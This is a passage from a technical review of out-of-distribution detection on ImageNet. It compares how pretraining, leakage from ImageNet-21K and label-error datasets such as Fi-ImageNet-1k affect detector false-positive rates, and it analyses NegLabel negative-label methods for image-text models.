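| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.1% → 85.6% | 65.3% → 50.7% | 54.4% → 45.4% |
| DeiT3-B, 384 pixels | 85.1% → 86.7% | 67.3% → 61.8% | 56.9% → 47.7% |
| DeiT3-B, 224 pixels | 83.8% → 85.7% | 70.3% → 64.8% | 61.9% → 53.2% |

On average, pretraining lowers the FPR95 of MSP by 12.9 points and that of the best detector by 17.2 points. Higher accuracy cannot explain all of the gain, even for MSP. With pretraining, EfficientNetV2-M gains only half a point of accuracy, yet its FPR95 with MSP falls by 14.6 points.

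The first row shows most clearly how better features help a feature-based detector. Without pretraining, replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance lowers the transformer's FPR95 by 9.5 points, from 69.5% to 60.0%. Pretraining alone, with MSP as the detector, lowers it by 17.6 points. Both changes together lower it by 42.0 points, to 27.5%, which is 14.9 points more than the sum of the separate gains. Switching to the better detector therefore helps this transformer much more after pretraining.

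The other pairs don't all follow this pattern. Over the seven pairs, pretraining lowers FPR95 by 13.4 points for relative Mahalanobis, 14.6 for Mahalanobis and 18.3 for ViM. The first two drops are close to the 12.9 points for MSP. Energy's FPR95 falls by 29.3 points, more than that of any of these feature-based detectors.

Energy had more room to improve, since its average FPR95 without pretraining was 79.5%. Several of these networks are of a kind whose overall logit level is misleading, and pretraining may partly correct that. The networks in a pair may also differ in their final training on ImageNet-1K, for example in using MixUp and CutMix, which can harm logit-based detectors. Better features are a good explanation for the transformer's result, but they are probably not the only reason for the gains elsewhere.

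### ImageNet-21K, CLIP and JFT

More pretraining data does not always improve detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared versions of the same vision transformer. Some were pretrained with CLIP on captioned images collected by either OpenAI or the open LAION project. Two of these were then trained to classify ImageNet-12K, a subset of ImageNet-21K with about 12,000 classes. All versions were finally trained on ImageNet-1K.

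| Pretraining of ViT-B, 384 pixels | Accuracy | NINCO FPR95, MSP | NINCO FPR95, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% |
| ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% |
| CLIP, OpenAI data | 86.2% | 64.9% | 53.7% |
| CLIP, LAION data | 86.6% | 61.9% | 49.1% |
| CLIP, OpenAI data, then ImageNet-12K | 87.0% | 48.8% | 39.1% |
| CLIP, LAION data, then ImageNet-12K | 87.2% | 50.2% | 40.1% |

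The two networks with CLIP pretraining alone classify slightly more accurately than the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but they accept about twice as many unfamiliar images. Adding ImageNet-12K to the pretraining lowers the best FPR95 by 9 to 15 points and raises accuracy by less than one point. Labels for thousands of specific classes therefore seem to teach the network distinctions that captions do not.

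Pretraining on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, helped even less. "Noisy student" training on these images, in which one network learns from labels produced by another, raised the accuracy of an EfficientNet-B7 from 84.9% to 86.8% and lowered the FPR95 of MSP from 66.8% to 63.2%. But with the best detector for each version of the network, FPR95 rose from 53.7% to 55.7%.

The training recipe matters as well as the data. One version of DeiT3-B has nearly the same architecture as the transformer in the table and was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but its best FPR95 is 47.7%, compared with 27.5% for the transformer in the table. This 20-point difference is about as large as the gap between ImageNet-21K and CLIP pretraining, so the results support conclusions about particular trained networks more firmly than conclusions about datasets.

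Later tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues on Fi-ImageNet-1k gave a similar order, with smaller differences. The best FPR95 averaged 73.7% after ImageNet-21K pretraining, 75.4% after JFT and 79.0% without pretraining. These tests confirm the earlier result on new images, but their fine-tuned CLIP and JFT networks are from the same generation as those in the NINCO study, so the tests don't show whether newer caption-trained models would close the gap after fine-tuning.

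Newer caption-trained models still do worse when they classify directly from class names, without training on ImageNet-1K. Eight such models, including SigLIP 2, had an average FPR95 of 60.9% on NINCO with MCM, a version of MSP for image-caption models. Letting the models also match images to thousands of other class names lowered the average to 40.7%. A much smaller transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached 24.2% with its best detector.

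DINOv3 comes closer to matching the models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It has 6.7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.7 billion images without labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept it frozen and trained only a linear layer on top to recognise the ImageNet-1K classes. Its best FPR95 on NINCO is 18.1%, close to EVA02-L's 16.9%. A network can therefore now reach a low error rate on NINCO without labelled ImageNet-21K images, although DINOv3 needed far more parameters and images to do so.

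### The leakage objection

ImageNet-21K pretraining may succeed because the network has already learned the OOD classes. ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD all take their photographs from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on the full collection has seen many of the test images together with their labels. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that training on this data makes ImageNet-O trivial. They had a similar concern about using CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet-21K covers many of the CIFAR-100 classes.

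The images are still OOD in the sense used here, because the final classifier has no output for their classes. But the test then measures whether a detector can reject objects the backbone has learned about, which may be much easier than rejecting new ones.

The word "trivial" overstates the effect of larger pretraining on the detectors in these studies. EVA02-L with its best detector still accepts 12.3% of the cleaned ImageNet-O sample. A network that kept its ImageNet-21K outputs could classify an image into the unfamiliar class and reject it for that reason. Fine-tuning replaces those outputs with 1,000 new ones, so a post-hoc detector has to rely on any information about that class that remains in the features and new logits.

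A detector may fail to reject a class even when its underlying model learned that class during pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave NINCO's photographs of Galápagos fur seals to a vision transformer that classifies into the ImageNet-21K classes, and it labelled 92% of them "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion". Yet the Mahalanobis distance on their best transformer, also pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, accepted 98% of the fur seals as in-distribution.

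### NINCO classes inside and outside ImageNet-21K

NINCO allows a more direct check because 55 of its 64 classes overlap with an ImageNet-21K class and nine do not. Bitterwolf and colleagues evaluated the two groups separately and found no substantial difference in how pretraining changed the results. On the overlapping classes, the Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained transformer had the lowest mean FPR95, at 26.8%. On the other nine, its mean FPR95 was 31.7%, and a few other combinations of detector and model did slightly better, the best being ViM on the pretrained ConvNeXt-B at 27.5%.

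Averaging their figures over the seven matched pairs gives a more mixed result. The table shows how much ImageNet-21K pretraining lowers the mean FPR95, in points.

| Detector | Nine classes outside ImageNet-21K | 55 classes inside ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Energy | 15.9 | 31.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 21.2 | 13.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| ViM | 21.8 | 17.7 |

Pretraining clearly helps with classes that ImageNet-21K does not contain. Mahalanobis and ViM gain more on these classes than on the classes inside ImageNet-21K, and relative Mahalanobis gains about the same on both, so familiarity with the classes doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gains across all five detectors. But MSP and Energy gain about twice as much on the classes inside ImageNet-21K, and leakage may explain some of that difference.

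Bitterwolf and colleagues themselves advise caution, because the groups differ in size and difficulty. With only nine classes in one group, one or two unusual classes can move its average by several points. Detectors also differ in which group they do better on, even without any pretraining on ImageNet-21K or other data. On a ConvNeXt-B trained this way, MSP does 11 points worse on the nine outside classes than on the others, while ViM does 11 points better.

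This check also covers only one kind of leakage. Only one NINCO class takes its photographs from ImageNet-21K, so pretraining may have included the other classes but probably not their test images. For ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, pretraining may have included both the classes and the test images.

### Backbones pretrained without labels

DINOv2 and DINOv3 provide another check because they were pretrained without class names. The table gives the best FPR95 for these two backbones and for the five that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested with ImageNet-21K labels.

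| Backbone | ImageNet-21K labels | NINCO | ImageNet-O | SSB-hard | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | Yes | 32.0% | 38.4% | 47.6% | 36.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 26.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 35.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 24.2% | 31.9% | 49.9% | 33.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Yes | 17.0% | 22.7% | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| EVA02-L | Yes | 16.9% | 18.0% | 33.1% | 18.8% |
| DINOv2-g | No | 29.3% | 30.6% | 48.5% | 40.7% |
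| DINOv3-7B | No | 18.1% | 30.6% | 51.4% | 38.4% |

DINOv3 does far better than the ResNet-50 on all four sets, so much of the progress does not depend on having learned the OOD classes by name. On NINCO, DINOv3 improves on the ResNet-50 by 41.3 points and EVA02-L by 42.5. DINOv3's gain is about three quarters of EVA02-L's on ImageNet-O, but only a little over half on SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD.

The results across test sets fit the leakage objection. DINOv3 beats SwinV2-B by 14 points on NINCO, but all five backbones with ImageNet-21K labels beat DINOv3 on SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD. EVA02-L's FPR95 is on average 12.6 points lower than DINOv3's on six test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, but the average difference is only 1.1 points on six sets from other sources, including NINCO.

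Leakage is the simplest explanation for this contrast, but there are others. On some of the outside sets, such as iNaturalist, neither network has much room to beat the other. Fine-tuning may also have adapted EVA02-L more closely to ImageNet's style of photograph than the linear layer could adapt DINOv3. The DINO models learned without labels, but they could still have trained on the test images, because their large training collections may include ImageNet-21K photographs. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the effect of labels than of the effect of having trained on an image before.

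The objection is weakest against the results on NINCO, where pretraining also helps with classes outside ImageNet-21K and a network trained without class labels nearly matches the best one. It is strongest against comparisons on ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD in which only some of the backbones were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Those comparisons can still help someone who expects ordinary objects that ImageNet-21K covers, such as doughnuts, because a detector may legitimately use what its backbone learned about them. They are a poor guide to how well a detector will handle a product or species missing from the pretraining data.

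Prior exposure to the test classes distorts comparisons between detectors less when they share a backbone, because the exposure is the same for all of them. A detector may still lead because it makes better use of features learned from those classes. Testing the detectors on a backbone trained only on ImageNet-1K as well would show whether the lead depends on that exposure.

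## Fi-ImageNet-1k: unfamiliar images that human labellers let through

Fi-ImageNet-1k is a set of 655 photographs from the ImageNet-1K validation set that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues presented it in a preprint in September 2026. Each photograph still has an ImageNet-1K label because human labellers approved a wrong one, whereas ImageNet-O consists of photographs that fooled a network. Fi-ImageNet-1k is also harder for trained classifiers than any of the earlier test sets.

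### Label errors in the validation set

According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the people who checked ImageNet's photographs only had to confirm or reject one proposed label, rather than choose among all the classes. Someone who has never seen an electric ray can easily approve that label for a photograph of another fish.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to relabel all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators used suggestions from several models to produce new labels, called ReImageNet. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. By the project's counts, 4,150 of the mislabelled images show an object from a different ImageNet-1K class, and 1,886 show no object from any of the classes. Only the second type can serve as OOD images.

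For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick had ecologists check the 13,450 ImageNet-1k validation images of wild animals. The ecologists found that 12% of the labels were wrong, and more than 90% in some classes.

The number of images without a valid class is less certain than these figures suggest. An earlier relabelling by Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, left 3,163 images without a label. The dataset card for *ReImageNet* gives the share as 4.7%, or about 2,350 images, while the paper gives 3.8%. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 images, which ReImageNet's annotators had marked "no ImageNet-1k class" (474 images) or "uncertain" (2,123). Neither paper reconciles the counts, but the relabelling was still under way, so they may come from different stages of it. The number of uncertain cases is large partly because Volkov and colleagues told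 annotators to choose "not sure" whenever they had any doubt, to avoid discarding valid images.

### From 2,597 candidates to 655 images

One of the candidates shows a Denison barb, a slender striped fish popular in aquariums, under the label "electric ray". Electric rays are flat and round, so the two are hard to confuse by sight. The error more likely came from the keyword "torpedo", which is another name for the ImageNet-1K class. Aquarium shops sell the Denison barb as the "torpedo barb".

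Two annotators examined every candidate independently. For each photograph they had five kinds of evidence:

1. A description from GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images. The model had to pick an ImageNet-1K class or, failing that, name the object as specifically as it could.
2. The results of a reverse image search, which can lead to the page where the photograph first appeared.
3. The original ImageNet-1K label.
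4. The ImageNet-1K classes that an image-text model ranks closest to the photograph.
5. The ImageNet-1K classes to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved other images with the same original label.

For the barb, the image-text model's ranking helps to rule out a similar-looking known fish, and the record of earlier corrections helps to rule out classes that people often confuse with electric rays. The annotators could call the photograph OOD only if they could name the fish and found no ImageNet-1K object anywhere in it. Otherwise they marked it as ID or ambiguous.

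If the two annotators agreed, their verdict was final. Otherwise, a third joined them to review the image, which counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed. Rozumnyi and colleagues left the ambiguous images out of their tests.

| Mark in ReImageNet | Candidates | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1K class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

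ReImageNet's annotators placed some images outside all 1,000 classes, but 42% of those images turned out to contain a known object. Some of these reversals may come from a difference in rules, because ReImageNet covers only objects that stand out at first sight, while an image counts as OOD only if it contains no known object anywhere. Still, trained people with good tools evidently make many mistakes on such images, so some of the final 655 are probably mislabelled too.

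Misidentified species are the most likely source of such errors, since 58% of the images show animals. Rozumnyi and colleagues call their annotators experts, but they describe experience in labelling images, not in zoology. Reverse image search partly makes up for this. Volkov and colleagues used it to correct a label from "Saharan horned viper" to sidewinder, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

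The 655 images cover 522 concepts. The annotators marked 358 of the images (54.7%) as close siblings of the original class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Some of the other 297 are only loosely connected to their label, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

### Results with classifiers

The table gives the lowest FPR95 that any of the 21 detectors reached with each backbone. The middle column shows the highest of these values among the 14 earlier test sets.

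| Backbone | NINCO | Hardest earlier set | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 32.0% | 55.0% | 73.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 26.3% | 52.2% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.2% | 60.8% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 29.3% | 60.5% | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 17.0% | 51.6% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 48.2% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 53.0% | 64.4% |

Even the best combination, DINOv3-7B with relative Mahalanobis++, accepts almost two thirds of the images. Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L lowers FPR95 by 42.5 points on NINCO but by only 15.2 points on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 22 more classifiers, and none had an FPR95 below 64.4%.

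Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowers FPR95 in all seven matched pairs of networks, but by an average of only 4.7 points. Changing the detector doesn't help much either. With EVA02-L, plain MSP accepts 70.5% of the images, only 5.5 points more than the best detector.

Errors in the training labels may be part of the reason. The training and validation images were collected the same way, so the training set probably contains similar mistakes. If 1.3% of the training images show no known object, as in the validation set, that would be about 17,000 photographs. Some of those labelled "electric ray" could show torpedo barbs, and a classifier trained on them would have learned to call the fish an electric ray. Accepting the fish as a known class would then be consistent with the training data. NINCO excludes Sumatran orangutans for a similar reason.

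Rozumnyi and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it can't account for all of the difficulty. Image-text models trained on captions rather than ImageNet-1K labels also do worse on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on NINCO, with eight such models averaging an FPR95 of 79.7% and 60.9% respectively when scored with MCM. This 19-point gap is much smaller than EVA02-L's 48-point gap, so the training labels may also contribute.

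### How NegLabel works

An image-text model such as CLIP gives images and matching text similar vectors. To classify an image x, it compares the image vector h(x) with the vector t of each class name and predicts the class with the most similar name. Both vectors are scaled to length one, and their similarity is the dot product h(x) · t.

MCM and other simple detectors for these models compare the image only with the 1,000 ID names. None of these names fits the barb, so the model can only choose the least bad one, and it may do so with high confidence. NegLabel, a method by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, adds the names of other things, called negative labels. It first turns each similarity into a positive weight:

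a(x, t) = exp(h(x) · t / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best match. Rozumnyi and colleagues set it to 0.01. With ID names t₁ to t_C and negative labels n₁ to n_M, the score is the share of the total weight that falls on ID names:

NegLabel(x) = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / [Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, n_m)]

Suppose the photograph of the barb has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.33 to "Denison barb", and ignore all other names. The score is

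e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e³³) = 1 / (1 + e³) = 0.05

so a detector would reject the image. The small temperature turns a difference of 0.03 in similarity into a factor of 20 in weight. If the only negative label is a distant one, such as "glacier", with a similarity of 0.20, the score is

e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e²⁰) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.99995

and the detector accepts the barb as an electric ray.

With 5,000 distant labels, each at a similarity of 0.20, the barb's score still drops to 0.82. A photograph with a similarity of 0.33 to its own ID name would score 0.99 against the same list. A long list of unrelated names therefore lowers the scores of images that match no ID name well, though far less than the right name does.

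### Which negative labels help

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several ways to choose the negative labels, using eight image-text models. The table gives the average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k across all eight models, along with the results for the weakest and strongest models.

| Negative labels | Number | Mean of eight models | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven detectors) | 0 | 77.8% | 87.0% | 71.8% |
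| WordNet | 5,000 | 74.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| EOE | 500 | 70.2% | 79.7% | 64.6% |
| Generated siblings | about 19,600 | 58.6% | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| WordNet and siblings | about 24,600 | 58.8% | 71.7% | 51.2% |
| True labels | 522 | 13.8% | 33.6% | 6.0% |

The original NegLabel takes its negative labels from WordNet and keeps those least similar to any ID name. This makes an ID photograph unlikely to match a negative label, but it also tends to discard close siblings of the ID classes. *NegAS* (2026), a method for detecting unfamiliar objects within a scene, generates its negative labels with a language model but also keeps the most distant ones.

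EOE, an earlier method, gives a language model the whole class list and asks for categories missing from it. Its results vary between repeated requests, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The prompt's wording also matters, since two of its three prompts do about as well as MCM or worse.

Rozumnyi and colleagues generated the siblings by asking GPT-5.4, separately for each ID class, for 20 things that are easy to confuse with the class in a photograph but lie just outside it, such as a Dutch shepherd for "German shepherd" or a ticket kiosk for "cash machine". This list beats WordNet and EOE on all eight models. With SigLIP2-g, it also scores 13 points higher than the best classifier. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the sizes of the WordNet and sibling lists partly by their results on Fi-ImageNet-1k itself, so the scores for both lists may be slightly optimistic.

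The siblings are much less useful on most other test sets. The table shows the mean FPR95 of the eight models with NegLabel.

| Test set | WordNet | Siblings | Both | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | – |
| Textures | 66.4% | 72.4% | 67.9% | 7.5% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| SSB-hard | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
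| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

WordNet contains many plant names, which may be why it does so well on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs. Over 13 other test sets, the average is 47.2% with WordNet, 58.3% with siblings and 46.8% with both. The combined list is therefore the better choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar images to expect. Compared with the siblings alone, it is 0.2 points worse on Fi-ImageNet-1k but 11.5 points better on average over the other sets.

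Fi-ImageNet-1k is the hardest test set for all eight trained classifiers in the comparison. For image-text models with sibling labels, however, Textures is considerably harder, and the FPR95 of 58.6% on Fi-ImageNet-1k is close to the average of the other sets.

### Whether the vocabulary is the limit

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the features of current image-text models are good enough for this task and that the negative vocabulary is what limits performance. Their main evidence is that, with the same models and images, mean FPR95 falls from 77.8% to 13.8% when the models are given the 522 correct names to choose from. The features must therefore contain most of the information needed to tell the unfamiliar objects from the known ones.

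However, using the true labels turns detection into classification among 1,522 known names, a list nobody has in practice. An operator who knew that Denison barbs would turn up could add them as another class. The 13.8% shows how well the features can work with the right names, but not that any method could find those names in advance.

The list of true labels also has a second advantage over the generated one, because it is short. Every additional negative label can take weight away from a genuine ID photograph. Suppose a picture of a German shepherd has a similarity of 0.32 to its own name and 0.31 to each of 20 sibling breeds. Its score is

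1 / (1 + 20e⁻¹) = 0.12

although the model identifies the breed correctly. If many ID photographs get such low scores, the threshold that accepts 95% of them has to drop, and more unfamiliar images pass. Some of the 45-point gap between the siblings and the true labels may therefore come from superfluous names rather than missing ones. Adding the true labels to the generated list would separate the two effects, but Rozumnyi and colleagues do not report this test. They also do not report how many of the 522 concepts GPT-5.4 had already listed.

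Another of their experiments suggests that a longer list is not enough. They merged ten generated lists into one averaging 74 names per ID class and varied how many names they used. On NINCO, FPR95 fell from 49.9% with five names per class to 40.6% with 60. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, it levelled off near 59% with 20 to 40 names and rose to 60.9% with all of them. Either the extra names seldom matched the unfamiliar objects, or they worsened the scores of ID photographs enough to cancel the benefit.

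The choice of model also matters. Given the same true labels, CLIP-B/16 accepts 33.6% of the images and SigLIP2-g only 6.0%, so the smaller model's features are still a serious limit. For the stronger models, the evidence shows only that their features can separate most of these objects when the right labels are among the choices. Nobody has shown how much a better automatic list of labels would achieve.

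GPT-5.4's double role may also favour the generated siblings. The annotators used the model's descriptions as part of their evidence, and the model later wrote the sibling labels, so the two sets of names may overlap more than if they came from independent sources. The annotators didn't simply copy the model, though. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a related study of difficult images, annotators confirmed or adopted a model's suggestion in only about half of cases.

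### Human confusion as a filter

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains images that ImageNet's original labellers accepted but to which ReImageNet's annotators could not confidently assign any class. Only 1.3% of the validation set met both conditions, so the images are not a random sample of unfamiliar objects. An FPR95 of 65% therefore describes images that confuse people, and the rate for unfamiliar images in general could be much lower. On 2,715 hand-cleaned images from eleven older test sets, EVA02-L's best FPR95 is 12.2%.

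Selection by people is fairer to different backbones than ImageNet-O's selection by ResNet-50, because it does not target one network's errors. But models still had some influence, because annotators saw their suggestions. Annotators also had to name each object, which removed photographs that nobody could identify and probably makes the result with the true labels look better.

Passing the original human check does not guarantee that an image is visually hard to classify, although Rozumnyi and colleagues say it does. A crowd worker may approve a wrong label out of haste or because of an ambiguous word, as probably happened with the torpedo barb. The high error rates show that the images are hard on average, but not that each one resembles its wrong label.

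The large share of close siblings explains only part of the difficulty. With MCM, the eight image-text models accept an average of 83.1% of the siblings. They also accept 75.6% of the other images, still well above their 60.9% on NINCO.

One of the set's strengths is that its images share an origin with the ID images, which leaves detectors few differences in style to exploit. ImageNet-OOD has much the same advantage, however, because its photographs come from ImageNet-21K.

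The set has only 655 images, but sampling error is at most about two points, far too little to explain the gap between its results and those on the other test sets. The images cover 522 concepts, little more than one image per concept, so unlike NINCO, the set cannot be used to identify which unfamiliar classes a detector tends to miss.

Independent checks are also difficult for now. According to the preprint, the data will be released once a journal or conference accepts the paper, but by early October 2026 there was no sign of a public release or a replication. The photographs are already in the ImageNet-1K validation set, and the public ReImageNet labels mark which images have no valid class or an uncertain one. Other researchers could use these to rebuild a similar pool of candidates, but they would have to repeat the manual review to find the OOD images in it.
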